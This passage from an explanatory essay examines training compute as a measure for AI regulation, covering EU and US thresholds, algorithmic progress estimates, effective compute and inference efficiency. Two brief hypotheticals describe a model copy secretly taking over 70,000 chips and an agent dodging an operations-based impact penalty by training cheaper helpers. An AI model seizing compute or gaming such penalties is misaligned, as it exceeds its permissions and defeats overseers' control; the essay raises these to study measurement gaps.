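Training computation, often shortened to "compute", is the number of arithmetic operations performed while a model learns from data. It is a total, like energy, whereas a computer's speed in operations per second is a rate, like wattage. An Nvidia A100, a chip that many AI developers used in the early 2020s, can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that speed, a thousand of them would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations.

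A developer uses all the training computation before the model starts work, while the pebble agent still has its energy budget to use. Training computation is therefore more like the energy an engineer used while designing the pebble machine than the 30 units in its battery.

### Why regulators count operations

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several reasons for measuring AI systems by the number of operations used to train them. Developers plan expensive training runs carefully, so they can estimate this number before training begins, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Companies that rent out chips can also check the number without seeing the model's design or data.

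The number of operations used to train a model is easy to estimate. A common rule multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports the same figure from the Austrian regulator.

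Training computation also tends to rise with ability. More computation usually reduces a model's prediction errors, a model with fewer errors is usually more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm. None of these links is reliable, and Heim and Koessler call training computation a very crude proxy for risk. They also like that it spares small developers, since even at the low rental price they assume, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

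The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Regulators presume that a general-purpose model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Regulators also use a lower figure, 10²³ operations, to help decide whether a model counts as general-purpose.

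Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments to the EU AI Act that took effect a week earlier postponed the rules for high-risk systems but, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, not the duties on general-purpose models.

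The EU's threshold dates from 2023. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) did list a review among the Commission's priorities for the year, though it reported that rules on energy reporting had become a lower priority.

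American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order used this threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold and puts heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act also uses it but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

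### From watts to operations

A data centre's wattage is easier for outsiders to estimate than its computation, but chips keep improving. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They fitted trends to the 57 that were among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Speed grew 2.5-fold a year and wattage doubled every year, while operations per second per watt rose by 34 per cent a year, almost entirely because of better chips. (Each trend comes from a separate fit, so the figures don't multiply exactly.)

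Wattage tracked most of the growth in computing speed over this period, but only because companies were building much bigger data centres. A company that replaced its chips at the same pace but kept its wattage constant would compute more than four times as fast after five years.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The computer speeds they list are theoretical maximums from chip makers, which real programs don't reach. If better software let a company reach 45 per cent of that maximum instead of 30 per cent, the company could train models 50 per cent faster, but its listed speed would stay the same.

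### From operations to ability

Counting operations directly avoids the problem of better chips, since an operation is the same on any hardware. Better algorithms are still a problem, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. The number of operations corresponds to the energy budget, and the number needed to reach a given ability corresponds to the energy needed per use.

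Estimating how fast that cost falls requires a common scale of ability, because most tests soon become too easy for new models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that

score = σ( α × (C − D) )

where C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100 per cent. A model scores 50 per cent on a test whose difficulty equals its ability. They then related ability to the number of training operations, F:

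C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same ability with exp(Δb/k) times fewer operations.

Three families of Llama models, each containing models of different sizes built with the same method, gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

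This estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. Each family contains only four models, so k is estimated from only twelve models in total. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold gain per year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold gain. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range from 3 to 40.

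In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a member of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, estimated how fast the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability was falling. For each level, the author listed the models that had reached it with less training computation than any before them, then fitted a line through those models. The median slope for 2023 to 2025 implies that the requirement fell by a factor of 16 a year, while an average with subjective weights gives a factor of 60. The author forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that it would be between 2 and 200.

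An earlier study led by Ho found a gain of about 3 times a year, but it covered the years 2012 to 2023 and measured only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. MIRI's figures include post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions or reason through problems.

The next table shows what three of these estimates imply for an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The costs are based on a constant price of $7 million per 10²⁵ operations.

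| Gain per year | Operations needed two years later | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $780,000 |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10²³ | $190,000 |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10²² | $27,000 |

In the first two rows, the new model is well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. In the last row, it is even below the figure for a general-purpose model.

Wattage does not reflect improvements in algorithms or chips. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and chips by 34 per cent a year, a data centre that kept its chips up to date and its wattage constant could train models to a given level about 65 times as often after two years.

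### A better model with a smaller count

Ranking models by training computation can also put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. But GPT-5 probably used less computation in its final training run, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

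Until about 2024, most developers of language models used a hundred times as much computation for pre-training as for post-training. Then researchers found ways to train models to reason at length, which made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI illustrates this by comparing a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with one that does equally well after $20 million of pre-training and the same post-training. It treats this tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate from limited data.

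The total computation used to develop a model depends on what the measurer counts, just as the number of joules depended on where the measurer drew the boundary. OpenAI probably used more computation for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 if we include the experiments before the final run. The EU's rules count post-training and the generation of synthetic training data, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. If a large model writes the training data for a small one, writing the data might take little computation, but nobody could have produced it without first training the large model.

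### Effective compute

One way to account for better algorithms is to multiply the number of operations by an efficiency factor. The result, called effective compute, is the amount of computation an older method would have needed to do equally well.

GPT-5's lead of 0.56 over GPT-4.5 corresponds to about 28 times as much effective compute (exp(0.56/k), with k = 0.168), even though GPT-5 probably used less actual compute. The values of k from the separate Llama families give a range of 16 to about 100 times. Even that range may be too narrow, because the calculation applies a relationship found in Llama models to another company's models.

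Companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models. In the first versions of their safety policies, OpenAI planned new tests after every twofold increase, Anthropic after every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind after every sixfold increase. A company can estimate how much its efficiency has improved by comparing its new methods with its old ones. Outsiders can't easily check the result without seeing trade secrets, which is one reason Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute yet.

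They also point out that effective compute always depends on the performance test used. Suppose a new training method improves a model's programming as much as using twenty times the computation would, but improves its translation only as much as using twice the computation would. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations then has an effective compute of 2 × 10²⁶ for programming and 2 × 10²⁵ for translation. The same problem arose with the pebble machine and the loom. Prediction error gives a smoother measure than either task, but it is less informative about what the model can do.

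The factor can also change with scale. Suppose an old method has a k of 0.168 and a new one has a k of 0.20, and they perform equally well with 10²¹ operations. A developer who compares them at that scale will find no gain. At 10²⁵ operations, the old method would need 5.8 times as much computation to match the new one, and at 10²⁶ it would need 9 times as much. Ho and colleagues warn that their model assumes the gain is the same at every scale, and they had too little data to test this.

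Researchers at the University of Chicago reviewed past algorithmic advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* and found that the largest ones had needed a great deal of computation to develop and validate. Multiplying a small developer's operations by an efficiency factor taken from the largest training runs would therefore probably overstate what the small developer can do.

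Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the gain might come from better data rather than algorithms, and warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If most of the gain does come from data, the right factor for a developer depends on the data it owns, and two developers with the same chips and published algorithms could have very different effective compute.

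### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) also measured efficiency, but while a model answers questions instead of while it learns. They divided the model's share of correct answers by the average wattage of the chip that runs it. They tested more than 20 models small enough to run on local hardware, on about a million questions from real conversations, reasoning problems and exams. For the conversations, another AI model judged whether the small model's answer was at least as good as a large model's.

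The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2 per cent of the questions correctly, and the reported figures imply that its chip drew about 293 watts. The best of 2025 answered 71.3 per cent correctly at about 171 watts. Accuracy rose 3.1-fold while wattage fell by a factor of 1.7, so intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Intelligence per joule, the relevant measure for an agent with a fixed amount of energy, rose 18-fold because newer hardware also finishes each answer sooner.

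Efficiency can change without a new model or chip. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that cloud hardware gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule when it handled 64 questions together instead of one at a time. They also simulated a day of 80 million questions, in which a program sent each question to either a small local model or a large one in a data centre. A program that chose correctly 80 per cent of the time used 64 per cent less energy than sending every question to the large model, with no loss in answer quality. Measuring the system's power by its energy use would therefore show a large drop, even though the system could do just as much.

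Like bits per joule, the ratio doesn't measure power, because a thousand identical computers score the same as one. It also depends on the mix of questions, since the best local model handled 88.9 per cent of the conversations but only 64.9 per cent of one large set of reasoning problems.

### Computation after training

A training threshold does not count the computation a model uses when people run it after training. Llama 3.1 405B needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. After 47 billion such answers, it would have used as much computation as its training did, but the figure compared with the threshold would still be the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations used in training.

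More computation during use can also produce better answers. A model can write 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it replies, or make a thousand attempts and keep the best. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the exchange rate between computation in training and computation during use could vary by task. A thousand attempts help a great deal with a combination lock, because it is immediately clear whether each one worked, but much less with medical advice if nobody can tell which answer is best.

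This trade may also inflate the estimates of algorithmic progress. Later models are more likely to reason at length, so the extra computation they use to answer each question may offset some of what their developers saved in training. MIRI's method would count the saving but not the extra computation.

Installed capacity has the opposite fault, because it includes computation that a particular system can't use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its computing capacity in 2024 for experiments rather than for final training runs or answering users. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, of which 70,000 run experiments, and one copy of its model runs on eight. If that copy secretly took over the 70,000 chips, it would have nearly 9,000 times its previous computing capacity. The data centre's wattage would hardly change, because those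 chips were already busy.

A random loss of power affects the measures differently. If a storm cuts off half the data centre, the wattage halves, and so does the number of copies that can run at once. The training total doesn't change, so it still reflects the ability of one copy but not the drop in what all the copies can do together. If a failure during training destroys a week's work and the developer repeats it, the total recorded by the chips will include an extra week of operations, although the model is no better. Calculating the total from the number of parameters and the amount of training data avoids this error.

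### A threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler recommend training computation as a first filter to identify models that need closer examination, but they don't claim that it measures a model's power. In their view, tests of the model's abilities and an assessment of its risks should then determine which precautions the developer has to take. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* similarly argues that a threshold is an easy though imperfect way to identify potentially dangerous models in advance.

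Using the threshold as a filter for further testing works well against the complaint that it catches harmless models. Their providers lose some time and money on tests, and can then argue that the stricter duties shouldn't apply. The filter works much less well for dangerous models below the threshold, because it doesn't select them for testing. Better algorithms move more models into that group each year.

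Lowering the threshold would catch some of them. But to keep up with a sixfold yearly gain, the EU would have to lower it from 10²⁵ to 2.8 × 10²³ operations within two years. The rules would then cover many small companies and universities, including those whose methods aren't good enough to produce a dangerous model. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise the threshold, for example if tests show that models just above it do little harm or if society gets better at defending itself.

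Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also decide that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk, using criteria such as its number of users and the quality of its training data. This helps with popular models, but a small developer's model might go unnoticed until someone has misused it.

The filter works best for finding the most advanced models of the moment, since their developers usually combine good algorithms with a lot of computation. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that GPT-5 has a smaller count than GPT-4.5, as long as both are above the threshold. The filter gets worse every year at identifying models that pose a fixed danger, such as the ability to help someone make a particular poison. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to usually become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, and some of the models that provide them can run on a personal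 computer.

The reply doesn't help with an impact penalty, because the penalty depends only on the measured amount, with no closer test afterward. If an agent is penalized for every operation it uses to train a helper, an algorithm that needs a sixth as many operations lets it train six equally capable helpers for the penalty it originally incurred for one.
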